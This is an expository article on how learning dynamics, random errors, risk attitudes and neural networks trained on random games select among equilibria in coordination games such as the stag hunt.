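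With three actions, two learners that respond sensibly to payoffs can reach different equilibria from the same starting belief. *Basins of Attraction*, by Golman and Page, traces the near-total disagreement between best-response learning and the replicator dynamic to misleading actions, which do well early and then disappear. For the overlap between the two rules' basins to vanish, the surviving actions must almost never be best replies at the start. In *Why Learning Doesn't Add Up* (2011), Golman mixes the replicator dynamic with a rule of imitating whoever did best. For one class of coordination games, adding even a little of a second rule changes which equilibrium the population reaches.

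### Learners that keep exploring

In Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, the learner estimates each action's payoff and adjusts that estimate towards the payoffs it receives. Under the softmax rule, it chooses actions with higher estimates more often but gives every action some probability. How much probability the actions with lower estimates get depends on an exploration rate.

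*Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, by Leonardos and Piliouras, studies a continuous-time version called smooth Q-learning. The probability *xᵢ* of action *i* grows at the rate

*β* × (payoff of *i* − average payoff) − *α* × (ln *xᵢ* − average of ln *x*).

The first part is the replicator dynamic. The second part pushes probabilities back towards uniform play. The exploration rate *δ* is *α*/*β*. Learning comes to rest at the points of the logit model with *λ* = 1/*δ*, where each action's probability is proportional to exp(payoff/*δ*). Leonardos and Piliouras prove that, with constant exploration rates, learning converges to a connected set of these points in every game with a potential, even if each player's payoffs must be rescaled by a different factor to fit the potential. Every 2x2 game with two strict equilibria has such a potential, but most 3x3 games do not.

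When exploration is high, learning has only one rest point, close to uniform play, so the starting belief hardly matters. If the learners then reduce exploration slowly enough, they stay near the rest point as it moves. In the stag hunt, it moves steadily from an even split towards Hare, so the learners end at the risk-dominant equilibrium.

A temporary increase in exploration can permanently move two learners from the better equilibrium, where both hunt stag, to the safer one, where both hunt hare. Learners who already hunt stag can keep doing so while exploration is low. If both increase exploration together, the probability of Stag at the nearby rest point falls to about 0.92, and that rest point vanishes at an exploration rate of about 0.28. The only remaining rest point has a probability of Stag of about 2 in 100,000, and the learners move towards it. They stay on the Hare side when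 exploration falls again, because rest points exist there all the way down to zero exploration.

Leonardos and Piliouras find that when the 50-50 test favours the same equilibrium for both players, they reach the risk-dominant equilibrium if even one of them explores enough. If the test favours different equilibria, the result depends on when and how strongly each player explores.

The asymmetric game is of the second kind. If both players always have the same exploration rate and lower it slowly from a high level, they follow the logit path to (B, B). If Row's rate is always a tenth of Column's, the effect is the same as multiplying Row's payoffs by ten, and the players end at (A, A). Zhang corrects an earlier claim by Theodore Turocy that the logit path always selects the risk-dominant equilibrium. Turocy's proof used the stronger condition that the equilibrium passes the 50-50 test for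 both players.

Other parts of the schedule can also affect which equilibrium learners reach. In *Dynamical selection of Nash equilibria using reinforcement learning*, Nicole and Sollich (2018) model a large number of traders who learn which of several markets to use. The traders approach an equilibrium as their choices become more sharply tied to payoffs and their memories grow longer, but the kind of equilibrium depends on how these two limits are taken.

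In 3x3 games, slowly reducing exploration can lead to an equilibrium that hardly any other criterion would pick. Zhang's thesis gives an example in which both players always receive the same payoff.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| **2** | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| **3** | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The equilibrium (1, 1) gives the highest payoff and is 1/2-dominant, so the pairwise test selects it too. Action 3 is the best reply to the uniform prior, so both linear tracing and fictitious play from that prior stay at (3, 3). But the logit path ends at (2, 2), according to Zhang's calculation with the game-theory software Gambit. Along this path, action 3 is the most common choice at first. Action 2 earns more than action 1 against action 3, so action 1 becomes rare. Action 3 then loses an advantage over action 2, and action 2 eventually becomes more common than action 3.

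Where the path ends also depends heavily on actions that no sensible player would use. Zhang proves that in any symmetric two-player game, adding one suitably chosen dominated action can make the path end at any given strict equilibrium. Suppose action 1 gives a payoff of 5 against itself and 2 against action 2, while action 2 gives 1 against action 1 and 4 against itself. The path ends at (1, 1), the risk-dominant equilibrium. Now add a third action that gives 0, 2 and 6 against actions 1, 2 and 3, and let actions 1 and 2 give 0 and 7 against it. The new action is always worse than action 2, but the path now ends at (2, 2). Learners who explore must sometimes play the dominated action, and this favors action 2 because its payoff against that action is 7, while action 1's is 0.

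## What does a population that makes random errors settle on?

Learners who never err stay at a strict equilibrium once they reach it, so their starting point determines the outcome. If they sometimes err, no equilibrium is permanent. An equilibrium is stochastically stable if the population spends almost all its time there as errors become very rare.

Two papers from 1993 introduced the use of random errors to select an equilibrium. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) studies a finite population in which more players adopt the more successful action over time, while random mutations occur in every period. In Young's (1993) model, players are drawn at random from a large population each round. They choose a best reply to a sample of recent play, but occasionally make mistakes. In 2x2 games with two strict equilibria, both models favour the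 risk-dominant one.

### Counting errors in the stag hunt

Suppose ten hunters play the stag hunt with one another. In every period, each hunter best-replies to the shares of Stag and Hare in the previous period, but with probability *ε* takes the other action by mistake. Stag is the best reply if more than 3/4 of the hunters chose it. Three errors in the same period are therefore enough to make Hare the best reply when everyone hunts stag, while eight are needed to make Stag the best reply when everyone hunts hare. In a large population, 1/4 of the hunters must err in the first case and 3/4 in the second.

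The chance of three errors is roughly proportional to *ε*³ and the chance of eight to *ε*⁸, so the ratio of the first to the second grows quickly as errors become rarer.

| Error probability | Average time before leaving Stag | Average time before leaving Hare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14 periods | 2.7 million periods |
| 0.01 | 8,800 periods | 226 trillion periods |

Even with an error probability of 0.1, Stag is the best reply in only about five periods in a million. The hunters' starting point affects only how long they take to reach Hare.

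If Row and Column players come from separate populations, errors in either population can start a move from one equilibrium to the other. In the asymmetric game from the earlier sections, Row wants to play A if more than 2/5 of Column players do, and Column wants to play A if more than 4/5 of Row players do. The easiest way out of (A, A) is for 1/5 of the Row players to err, and the easiest way out of (B, B) is for 2/5 of the Column players to err. With populations of equal size, (B, B) is therefore harder to leave. It is also risk dominant. In such games, the equilibrium that is harder to leave is always the risk-dominant one, because both properties hold exactly when the thresholds for playing that equilibrium add up to less than 1.

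Unequal population sizes can change the result, because it depends on the number of errors needed to leave each equilibrium rather than the share of players who make them. With 300 Row players and 100 Column players, the formula in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* implies that leaving (A, A) takes about 60 errors and leaving (B, B) about 40. The population then spends almost all its time at (A, A), although (B, B) is risk dominant.

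### Counting errors in Young's game

Young's 3x3 game has three strict equilibria. Here again are the row player's payoffs.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| **2** | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| **3** | 0 | 5 | 8 |

If everyone plays 1 and then a share *q* switches to 2 by mistake, action 1 yields 6 − 6*q* and action 2 yields 5 + 2*q*. Action 2 becomes the best reply once *q* is above 1/8. If everyone plays 2 and a share *q* switches to 3 by mistake, action 2 yields 7 − 2*q* and action 3 yields 5 + 3*q*, so the population moves to 3 once *q* is above 2/5.

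The move from 3 back to 2 takes fewer errors if players err to action 1 than if they err to action 2, which 3/5 of the population would have to do. If a share *q* errs to 1, action 3 pays 8 − 8*q* and action 2 pays 5, so action 2 becomes the best reply once *q* is above 3/8. Action 2 is then better for the players who erred, too.

Leaving 3 therefore takes a share of 3/8, slightly less than the 2/5 needed to leave 2. To predict which of the three equilibria is selected, we also have to account for the different routes between them. Young proved a theorem for this purpose, which *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zardini and colleagues, 2024) restates. It uses trees. Each tree has one equilibrium as its root and one arrow out of each of the others, so that following the arrows always leads to the root. A tree's total is the sum of the errors that its arrows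 require. The stochastically stable equilibrium is the root of the tree with the smallest total.

This method comes from an exact formula for processes that move at random among finitely many states and can reach every state from every other. The long-run share of time the process spends in a state is proportional to a sum over all trees rooted at that state. Each tree adds the product of the probabilities of its moves. A move that takes *k* errors has probability roughly *ε* to the power *k*, so the product for a tree is roughly *ε* to the power of its total number of errors. When *ε* is tiny, the tree with the fewest errors outweighs all the others.

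| Root | Cheapest tree | Total share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 to 2, and 3 to 2 | 1/8 + 3/8 = 0.500 |
| 3 | 1 to 2, and 2 to 3 | 1/8 + 2/5 = 0.525 |
| 1 | every tree needs a move into 1 | more than 1.2 |

No other tree can improve on the first two totals, because each arrow in them leaves its equilibrium with the fewest possible errors. Trees rooted at 1 require many errors because action 1 is a best reply only when at least 5/6 of the population plays it. The population therefore spends almost all its time at (2, 2), even though (3, 3) is payoff dominant and beats (2, 2) in Harsanyi and Selten's pairwise test.

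The margin is small. In a population of 40, leaving 2 takes 17 errors and leaving 3 takes 16. Raising the payoff at (3, 3) from 8 to 8.2 would make (3, 3) stochastically stable instead. The result also requires people to make a rather strange mistake, switching from 3 to 1 when everyone else plays 3. A player who does this gets 0 instead of 8, while switching to 2 by mistake would still bring 5.

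### Larger games with a clear answer

We don't need to compare trees when a larger game has a 1/2-dominant equilibrium. *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability...* (Ellison 2000) shows that such an equilibrium is stochastically stable in games of any size. Ellison compares the radius of an equilibrium, which is the number of errors needed to leave its basin of attraction, with its coradius, which is the number needed to reach that basin from the least favourable starting point. If the radius is larger, the population spends almost all its time at that equilibrium. A 1/2-dominant action is the best reply even when slightly less than half the population plays it, so more than half must err to leave its basin and less than half must err to reach it.

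The answer is also clear for games with a potential if players make logit errors, which are less likely the more payoff they lose. In log-linear learning, one randomly chosen player moves at a time and picks each action with probability proportional to exp(*λ* × payoff), given the others' current actions. The long-run share of time at each outcome is then proportional to exp(*λ* × potential). In the stag hunt, the potential is 3 at (Hare, Hare), 1 at (Stag, Stag) and 0 elsewhere. Two hunters spend 81% of their time at (Hare, Hare) and 11% at (Stag, Stag) when *λ* = 1, and 98% and 2% when *λ* = 2.

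Log-linear learning can select a different equilibrium from the logit path, although both use the same formula for choices. In Zhang's common-payoff game from the previous section, the path ends at (2, 2), but log-linear learning selects (1, 1), which has the highest potential. Players on the path respond to each other's mixed strategies and never jump to a distant equilibrium, whereas in log-linear learning a run of errors can move them to one. The prediction depends on players continuing long enough for this to happen.

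### Does it matter which errors people make?

James Bergin and Barton Lipman raised the most serious objection to these models in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (1996). They proved that if error rates can depend on what the population is doing, then for any strict equilibrium there are rates that make it stochastically stable, even as all the rates go to zero.

Suppose the ten hunters err with probability *ε* when Hare is the best reply, but only with probability *ε*³ when Stag is. Leaving Stag still takes three errors, but the probability of all three is now roughly proportional to *ε*⁹. Leaving Hare takes eight errors, with a probability roughly proportional to *ε*⁸. As *ε* goes to zero, the hunters spend almost all their time hunting stag.

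The usual reply is that error rates need a justification. If people are more careful when they would lose more by a mistake, the stag hunt doesn't support these rates, because a hunter who errs alone loses 1 at Stag and 3 at Hare. Eric van Damme and Jörgen Weibull modeled this idea in *Evolution in Games with Endogenous Mistake Probabilities* (2002). In their model, taking more care makes mistakes less likely but takes effort, and the risk-dominant equilibrium is again selected in 2x2 games.

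Logit errors lead to the same conclusion in symmetric 2x2 games. We can measure how hard an equilibrium is to leave by adding up the payoff lost through each error on the way out. In a large population of stag hunters, the loss falls from 1 for the first error to 0 when 1/4 of the hunters have erred, for a total of 1/8 times the population size. For hare hunters, it falls from 3 to 0 over 3/4 of the population, for a total of 9/8 times the population size.

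In Young's game, however, weighting errors by the payoff they lose reverses the result. If everyone plays 3, the way out with the smallest total loss is now through errors to action 2. The loss from an error starts at 3 and falls to 0 when 3/5 of the population has erred, for a total of 0.9. Fewer errors to action 1 are needed, but their losses start at 8 and total about 2.0. On the way from 2 to 3, the loss starts at 2 and falls to 0 when 2/5 of the population has erred, for a total of 0.4. So (3, 3) is stochastically stable with logit errors and (2, 2) with equally likely errors. The reply to Bergin and Lipman is therefore convincing for symmetric 2x2 games, but it doesn't settle which equilibrium to expect in a 3x3 game, because neither assumption about errors is contrived.

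Other kinds of noise can favour efficient outcomes even in 2x2 games. In *Muddling Through* (1997), Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson study noise that comes from mistakes in learning itself. They give conditions under which the population selects the payoff-dominant equilibrium, and others under which it selects the risk-dominant one. They compare risks in a "fitness game", which records how well each action spreads rather than its payoff.

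Zhang and colleagues describe a rule that engineers can build into artificial agents, in which each agent is either content or discontent. A content agent nearly always repeats its last action, while a discontent one picks an action at random and is more likely to become content if the payoff is high. When every agent's payoff depends on what others do, the agents almost always end up at the outcome with the largest total payoff, which may not be an equilibrium, so in Aumann's version of the stag hunt they would hunt stag.

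### How long does selection take?

A population of 100 hunters who all meet one another and err with probability 0.01 needs 26 simultaneous errors to leave Stag, which would happen about once in 3 × 10²⁸ periods. A long-run prediction is of little use if the population will stay near its starting point for longer than anyone could observe.

*Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (Ellison, 1993) shows that how long the population takes to switch to Hare depends on who plays with whom. Suppose the 100 hunters stand in a circle and each plays only with the two next to them. A hunter with one neighbour playing Hare expects 2 from Stag and 3 from Hare, so chooses Hare. If two adjacent hunters switch to Hare by mistake in the same period, each has a neighbour playing Hare, so both keep playing it, and the hunters on either side of them switch in the next period. Hare spreads by one hunter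 on each side per period and takes over the circle in about 50 periods.

Two adjacent hunters err together about once every 100 periods, so the whole change to Hare takes a few hundred periods at most. Stag does not spread this way, because a hunter returns to Stag only if both neighbours hunt stag. A group of stag hunters surrounded by hare hunters therefore shrinks from its ends.

Limited information also shortens the wait. In Young's model, players see only a random sample of recent play. If each hunter looks at ten past actions and the next few hunters happen to see the same three errors, those errors can start a move away from Stag in a population of any size. Random sampling also helps players escape cycles of miscoordination, because they no longer all react to the same record.

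In games with more actions, intermediate equilibria can speed up the change. Ellison's 2000 paper shows that populations move faster in a series of small steps than in one large step. In Young's game with 40 players, a population moving from equilibrium 1 to 3 needs 6 errors to reach 2 and then 17 more to reach 3. It can stay at 2 in between, so the 23 errors needn't all happen together, and the expected wait is roughly proportional to 1/*ε*¹⁷ rather than 1/*ε*²³.

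These replies show that selection can be fast, but not that it always is. *The Explanation of Social Conventions by Melioration Learning* (Zschache, 2017) simulated 50,000 pairs of learners who chose at random 10% of the time and otherwise chose the action with the higher average past reward. Their play had stabilised after 1,000 rounds, but some pairs were at an equilibrium that was risk dominated and worse for both players. A learner who averages over all past rewards responds less and less to new ones, so later errors may have little effect.

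### Learners who seek or avoid risk

All these models assume that players compare average payoffs. The September 2026 paper *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* replaces the average of an uncertain payoff *R* with

(1/*β*) × ln(average of exp(*βR*)).

A positive *β* gives high payoffs more weight and makes the players risk seeking, while a negative *β* gives low payoffs more weight and makes them risk averse. As *β* approaches 0, the formula approaches the ordinary average.

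In the stag hunt, the share of stag hunters needed to make Stag the best reply becomes

(exp(3*β*) − 1)/(exp(4*β*) − 1).

This share is about 0.97 when *β* is −1, 3/4 when *β* is 0 and about 0.36 when *β* is 1. With equally likely errors, the population selects Stag if the share is below 1/2, which happens when *β* is above about 0.61. At that value, a hunter is indifferent between a certain 3 and an even chance of 4 or 0. With logit errors, the population selects Stag only when *β* is above about 0.90.

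With equally likely errors, this result is consistent with risk dominance once the payoffs are transformed. Ranking actions by the formula is the same as ranking them by the average of (exp(*βR*) − 1)/*β*, so we can apply this function to each payoff in the table and treat the hunters as risk neutral. In the new table, (Stag, Stag) is risk dominant exactly when *β* is above 0.61.

The paper's theorem for larger games covers symmetric games with any number of actions and equally likely errors. An equilibrium (*i*, *i*) is strongly payoff dominant if its payoff is higher than any payoff another action can give, whatever the opponent does. It is strongly maximin if the lowest payoff from action *i* is higher than the payoff from any other action against *i*. In a large enough population, sufficiently risk-seeking players select a strongly payoff-dominant equilibrium if one exists, and sufficiently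 risk-averse players select a strongly maximin equilibrium if one exists.

Under the theorem, the attitude is strong enough if *β* is above ln 2/*δ* in the first case or below −ln 2/*δ* in the second, where *δ* is the gap in the relevant comparison. In the stag hunt, (Stag, Stag) is strongly payoff dominant with a gap of 4 − 3 = 1, so Stag is guaranteed when *β* is above 0.69. (Hare, Hare) is strongly maximin with a gap of 3 − 0 = 3, so Hare is guaranteed when *β* is below −0.23. The exact switching point of 0.61 lies between these bounds, which are sufficient but not necessary.

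The proof shows that a strong enough attitude to risk makes the equilibrium action a best reply even when slightly less than half the population plays it. Ellison's comparison of radius and coradius then applies, as it does to a 1/2-dominant equilibrium. In Young's game, (3, 3) is strongly payoff dominant with a gap of 1, so players with *β* above 0.69 select it, whereas risk-neutral players select (2, 2). The theorem does not cover risk-averse players in that game, because (2, 2) narrowly fails to be strongly maximin. Action 2 guarantees a payoff of 5, but action 3 also earns 5 against action 2.

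The paper also includes simulations of a 2x2 game with two populations of 100 players. More runs ended near the first population's preferred equilibrium when that population was more risk seeking. But each revision had an error probability of only about 0.00005, and a run lasted 1,500 revisions, so most runs contained no errors. The runs started from an even split and show which basin of attraction the players entered, rather than which equilibrium errors select over time. A calculation for a game with four actions and 20 players is better evidence because it gives the exact long-run share of time spent in each state. As *β* rises, the population moves from the strongly maximin equilibrium towards the strongly payoff-dominant one.

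## What did neural networks trained on a billion 2x2 games select?

The learners in the last two sections play one game over and over. Condorelli and Furlan (2024), in *Deep Learning to Play Games*, trained learners that almost never play the same game twice. Their May 2025 revision, *Deep Learning Across Games*, uses smaller networks and counts results slightly differently.

### Two networks and a stream of random games

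One neural network plays Row and another plays Column. Each takes all eight payoffs of a 2x2 game as input, passes them through eight layers of 256 units and outputs a probability for each of its two actions. These probabilities depend on about 460,000 adjustable numbers in each network, called weights, which start at random values.

Scaling each player's payoffs to mean zero and variance one turns Row's stag hunt payoffs of 4, 0, 3 and 3 into 1, −5/3, 1/3 and 1/3. Two numbers are then enough to describe a player's table, as latitude and longitude describe a point on a globe. Training draws each player's point uniformly at random.

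In the main experiment, the networks played 2³⁰ games, about 1.07 billion, in batches of 128. After each batch, the training program slightly adjusted each network's weights to reduce that network's loss.

The networks need both players' payoffs as input. Condorelli and Furlan point out that a network given only its own payoffs would learn the best reply to an opponent who picks actions at random. This is the same as applying the 50-50 test, which leaves the players uncoordinated in the asymmetric game.

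### Why square the regret?

Row's regret *R* is the payoff of its best action against Column's strategy minus the payoff of the strategy it actually played. The loss is *R*²/2. Column's strategy counts as fixed when the program adjusts Row's weights, so the payoff of Row's best action doesn't depend on those weights. The gradient, which tells the program how the loss changes with each weight, is therefore

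gradient of loss = −*R* × gradient of Row's expected payoff.

Moving the weights against this gradient raises Row's expected payoff, and the size of each step is proportional to the regret. If the network already plays a best reply, its regret is zero and its weights don't change.

With plain regret as the loss, the factor *R* disappears, and the network follows its own payoff. This is enough to learn pure equilibria but not mixed ones. In the 2024 draft, networks that minimised plain regret did well in games with a pure equilibrium. In games with only a mixed equilibrium, the larger of the two players' regrets averaged 0.97 in normalised payoff units, compared with 0.66 for random play over all games.

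The problem arises in games where Row wants to match Column and Column wants to avoid a match. Two players who follow plain payoffs cycle around the mixed equilibrium. Squaring the regret shrinks the cycle. Suppose Row plays A with probability 0.8. If A is better than B by some amount *g*, Row's regret is 0.2*g*, but if B is better by the same amount, it is 0.8*g*. The push back towards the middle is therefore four times as strong as the push further out.

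Condorelli and Furlan tested the trained networks on 131,072 new games. They divided each player's regret by that player's payoff range and took the larger of the two results, a measure called MaxReg. MaxReg averaged 0.001 for the networks, compared with 0.259 for random play. Most of the remaining regret was in the one-eighth of games that have no pure equilibrium.

### Which equilibrium did they choose?

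Another eighth of the test games (16,564) had two pure equilibria and a mixed one. The networks output probabilities, so their play never matches a pure equilibrium exactly, and Condorelli and Furlan count it as a choice of the nearest equilibrium. To measure the distance to an equilibrium, they compare the probabilities that the network and the equilibrium give to one of each player's actions, and take the larger of the two players' differences.

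In the stag hunt, suppose the networks play Stag with probabilities 0.02 and 0.05. These strategies are at a distance of 0.05 from (Hare, Hare), 0.73 from the mixed equilibrium and 0.98 from (Stag, Stag), so the networks count as choosing (Hare, Hare). If one network played Stag and the other Hare, the nearest equilibrium would be the mixed one. Failures to coordinate therefore can't count as choices of the risk-dominant equilibrium, except when the two products of deviation losses are exactly equal.

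The networks chose the risk-dominant equilibrium in 99.0% of these games. This figure alone doesn't rule out other criteria, because the risk-dominant equilibrium is often also the utilitarian one, which maximises the sum of payoffs. In the 2024 draft's test games, the two coincided about 67% of the time. It is more telling that the networks chose the risk-dominant equilibrium in 98.4% of the games where the two differed.

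The networks chose the risk-dominant equilibrium even when both players would have preferred another. The draft's sample included about 2,400 games with a payoff-dominant equilibrium that was not risk dominant, as in the stag hunt, and the networks chose the risk-dominant equilibrium in 99.2% of them. Payoff dominance therefore has at most a very weak effect on this kind of learner.

### Do the networks satisfy the axioms?

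Harsanyi and Selten derived the product rule from axioms, and Condorelli and Furlan checked whether the networks satisfy similar axioms. To test this, they changed each game in ways that should not affect the choice and measured how much the networks' strategies changed, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Change to the game | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Swap the two players | 0.008 |
| Reorder the actions | 0.005 |
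| Change payoffs but not best replies | 0.048 |
| Raise payoffs at the chosen equilibrium | 0.000 |
| Remove a dominated action for each player | 0.043 |

These averages come from the summary table in the revised paper. The text beside it gives lower averages, such as 0.026 instead of 0.048 for changes that preserve best replies. The table also lists 90th percentiles, but some of these are inconsistent with the averages. If a tenth of the distances for swapping players were at least 0.143, as listed, their average would be above 0.014.

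The tests with reordered actions and changed payoffs measure distance from the average strategy across all versions of a game. The last test uses 3x3 games in which each player has exactly one dominated action. It compares the strategy of a network trained on 3x3 games with that of a network trained on 2x2 games, which plays the game left after those actions are removed. The two strategies are usually close, but in at least 1% of cases the networks play opposite actions.

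Any rule that always selects the risk-dominant equilibrium of a 2x2 game passes the first four tests, so these results add little to the 99% figure. They are still a useful check that the networks haven't settled on an arbitrary convention. Two networks that train together could, for instance, learn to play whichever equilibrium comes first in the table.

### Other networks and other training games

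The main selection figures come from a single pair of networks. Condorelli and Furlan also trained pairs with half or twice as many units per layer, pairs whose two networks differed, and pairs with other batch sizes, a non-uniform distribution of games or a constant learning rate. They report how far these pairs' play was from the original pair's, but not how often these pairs played the risk-dominant equilibrium.

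In games with at least one pure equilibrium, the average distance was only 0.01 or 0.02, but most of these games have just one equilibrium, so there was no choice to make. The standard deviation is more informative because switching from one pure equilibrium to the other gives a distance close to 1, so even a few switches would raise it noticeably. For the networks of other sizes it was at most 0.06, so at most about 3% of the games with several equilibria could have involved a switch. When the program adjusted the weights after every game, it was 0.11, which allows up to about 10%. So a pair that starts from different random weights probably makes nearly the same choices, but measuring selection rates directly for many pairs would give better evidence.

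Networks can also learn from part of the space of games. Condorelli and Furlan cut each player's globe of payoff tables in half in two ways. The first way gives a half that contains at least one version of every possible pattern of best replies. The second gives a half that contains only tables in which the player's two diagonal payoffs add up to more than the other two, which excludes half of the patterns.

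Combining these halves gives three quarters of the space of 2x2 games. In the first, both players' tables come from the half with every pattern. In the second, only one player's table does, and in the third, neither does. Only the networks trained on the third quarter failed to generalize to the rest of the space. Every game in that quarter has a pure equilibrium, and none has two pure equilibria off the diagonal. The networks can therefore handle payoffs unlike those they trained on, but only if their training covers enough of the ways one player's best reply can depend on the other's action.

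In another test, each network learned from a single action drawn from the opponent's mixed strategy, which is closer to what a person playing a game would observe. Squared regret then has a flaw. Suppose Row loses *u* by playing B when Column plays A, and *v* by playing A when Column plays B. If Column plays A with probability *q*, the probability of A that minimises Row's average squared regret is

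*qu*²/(*qu*² + (1 − *q*)*v*²).

With equal losses and *q* = 0.6, Row plays A with probability 0.6 because the loss rewards hedging, although always playing A would earn more. In games with only a mixed equilibrium, play ended an average of 0.28 away from the original pair's play.

Plain regret doesn't have this flaw, but networks trained on it failed to settle in those same games, where their MaxReg stayed at 0.18, worse than random play. In games with a pure equilibrium, these networks were on average only 0.01 away from the original pair. Given the standard deviation of 0.08, they can have chosen a different equilibrium in at most about 5% of the games with several equilibria. Squaring the regret therefore matters for learning mixed equilibria, but it can't be the main reason the networks choose risk-dominant ones.

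### Does the starting point explain the choice?

Untrained networks give both actions roughly equal probability. In the 2024 draft, average regret stays at the level of random play for about 140 updates, then falls by more than 80% over roughly the next 30. By then the networks have played only about 22,000 of their billion games.

Training resembles linear tracing and fictitious play from the uniform prior, which always select the risk-dominant equilibrium of a 2x2 game if there is one. At first each network faces an opponent that plays almost at random, so it should learn to prefer the best reply to the uniform prior. As the opponent's play becomes more definite, the network should respond to that play instead. But Condorelli and Furlan don't prove any link between training and these procedures.

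The first step of this process can't fully explain the result. In a random 2x2 game with two strict equilibria, the 50-50 test favours the same equilibrium for both players only half the time, by symmetry. In the other half, one player has to give up the action it first prefers. Since the networks chose the risk-dominant equilibrium in 99% of these games overall, they must have done so in at least 98% of the games where the players' first preferences conflict.

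We can work out which player would give in if the networks learned each game separately, from exactly 50-50 and in very small steps. With squared regret, the player with the larger value of

(*u* + *v*)² × ∫ (*m* − *x*)²/(*x*²(1 − *x*)³) d*x*

gets the equilibrium that its own 50-50 test favours. Here *u* and *v* are the player's normalised deviation losses, *m* is the larger of the player's threshold and 1 minus that threshold, and the integral runs from 1/2 to *m*. As with the replicator dynamic, the result depends on how much each player has at stake as well as on the thresholds.

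In the asymmetric game, the value is 0.17 for Row and 3.6 for Column, so separate learning would end at (B, B), the risk-dominant equilibrium. In a variant of this game, Column gets an extra 20 whenever Row plays A.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3, 21 | 0, 20 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 2, 4 |

The best replies don't change, so (B, B) is still risk dominant. But Column's payoffs now depend mostly on what Row does, and normalising them shrinks the part that Column controls. Column's value falls to 0.11, and separate learning would end at (A, A).

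By a rough calculation, learning each game separately from a 50-50 start would miss the risk-dominant equilibrium in about 4% of random games with two strict equilibria. The networks missed it in 1%, which suggests that learning many games with the same weights also favors risk dominance.

### A second explanation: similar games get similar play

A network's output changes continuously with the payoffs. Condorelli and Furlan mention this to explain how the networks learn mixed equilibria, but it might also explain why the networks select risk-dominant ones.

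In the stag hunts where a hare is worth *x*, suppose that partway through training both networks hunt stag when *x* is clearly below 3 and hare when it is clearly above 3. In between, the probability of Stag must pass through 1/2. If both networks reach 1/2 at *x* = 3, Stag earns 2 on average in that game and Hare earns 3. Training then pushes both towards Hare, and the switching point moves to a lower *x*. It stops at *x* = 2, where Stag and Hare earn the same against a 50-50 opponent and the risk-dominant equilibrium changes.

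In asymmetric games, the two networks may reach a 1/2 probability of playing A at different payoffs. If both shift from one action to the other equally sharply and symmetrically, then Column's probability of A at the payoffs where Row's is 1/2 and Row's probability of A at the payoffs where Column's is 1/2 add up to 1. The rest of the argument is the same as Van Damme and Carlsson's for noisy payoffs and leads to the product rule. The networks receive exact payoffs, but they can't play completely differently in very similar games, which has much the same effect as noise.

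This is only a sketch. Real networks may not change over as sharply, and nobody has shown that training moves the changeover point in this way. But it would explain why the networks' choices mostly don't depend on the stakes, which separate learning doesn't explain.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

If the starting point decides the outcome, changing it should change which equilibrium the networks select. One simple change is to shift a weight in each network's last layer so that the untrained networks play the first action in the table with probability 0.9. In the original asymmetric game, linear tracing from that prior ends at (A, A) when A is listed first and at (B, B) when B is. If the trained networks also favoured the first action, that would be strong evidence that their starting point matters. If they still chose the risk-dominant equilibrium whichever action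 was listed first, the second explanation would be more plausible. The experiment would need many pairs of networks with different random weights, and some should start with a bias that is harder to unlearn than one set by a single weight.

A small study, *Learning Correlated Equilibrium Via Neural Network Regret Minimisation* (Sampat, 2026), found that later training on random games largely removed the networks' early preference for payoff-dominant play. However, these networks ended with a MaxReg of 0.14 and often played mixed strategies.

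Another test would follow the networks during training, using the copies that Condorelli and Furlan saved at 128 stages for the 2024 draft. If training resembles tracing, the early copies should lean towards (A, B) in the asymmetric game, and Row should switch to B in later ones. The same check on thousands of games would show whether the player who switches is usually the one that tracing predicts.

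Both experiments can use existing software. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of software repositories, lists the project's public code, with an example command that trains a pair of networks on about 34 million 2x2 games. Condorelli and Furlan's online tool shows the trained networks' strategies for any 2x2 or 3x3 game. Entering the game with the extra 20 would quickly test separate learning, although a single game can't settle the question.

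### How far does the result reach?

The networks receive both players' exact payoffs, and in the main experiment each learns from the opponent's full mixed strategy. People rarely have either kind of information. Training on sampled actions instead withholds the full strategy, but no version of the experiment hides the opponent's payoffs or makes them uncertain. Condorelli and Furlan suggest studying imprecisely observed payoffs in future work.

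The two networks also learn together from the start, so we can't infer from the 99% figure how either would play against a person or a network with a different training history. All the games have two players, and even then the agreement with risk dominance weakens when each player has a third action.

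## Why does agreement with risk dominance fall in 3x3 games?

Condorelli and Furlan trained another pair of networks on 3x3 games, using the same method but layers of 512 units instead of 256. On new games, these networks had an average MaxReg of 0.012, so they usually played close to an equilibrium, though not as close as the 2x2 networks, which averaged 0.001. In games with several equilibria, they chose the one that linear tracing selects (the tracing equilibrium) only 75.5% of the time, compared with 99.0% in 2x2 games.

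The 2024 draft reported about 80% agreement. Its networks had 33.6 million weights each, compared with about 1.85 million in the revision, and trained on twice as many games. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the draft left out games in which the networks' play was more than 0.1 away from every equilibrium, while the revision includes them and counts the nearest equilibrium as the networks' choice.

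Four explanations for the fall seem plausible. The networks may not have finished learning, or 3x3 games may have too many equilibria. Linear tracing, or the prior it started from, may be the wrong benchmark. The networks may also follow a different rule that matches risk dominance only in 2x2 games.

### What did the networks choose instead?

If high payoffs attracted the networks, they should mostly select the utilitarian equilibrium when they don't select the tracing equilibrium. The results depend on whether the tracing equilibrium is also utilitarian.

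| Networks' choice | Tracing equilibrium is utilitarian | Tracing equilibrium is not utilitarian |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing equilibrium | 80.7% | 67.8% |
| Utilitarian equilibrium | same as above | 25.9% |
| Another equilibrium | 19.3% | 6.3% |

For these figures to average 75.5%, the two equilibria must coincide in about 60% of the games. In those games the tracing equilibrium already has the highest total payoff, so a tendency to choose high total payoffs can't explain the networks' misses, which make up about 11.5 of the 24.5 percentage points of disagreement. Another 2.5 points come from games where the networks chose neither equilibrium. The tendency could therefore explain at most about 10.5 points.

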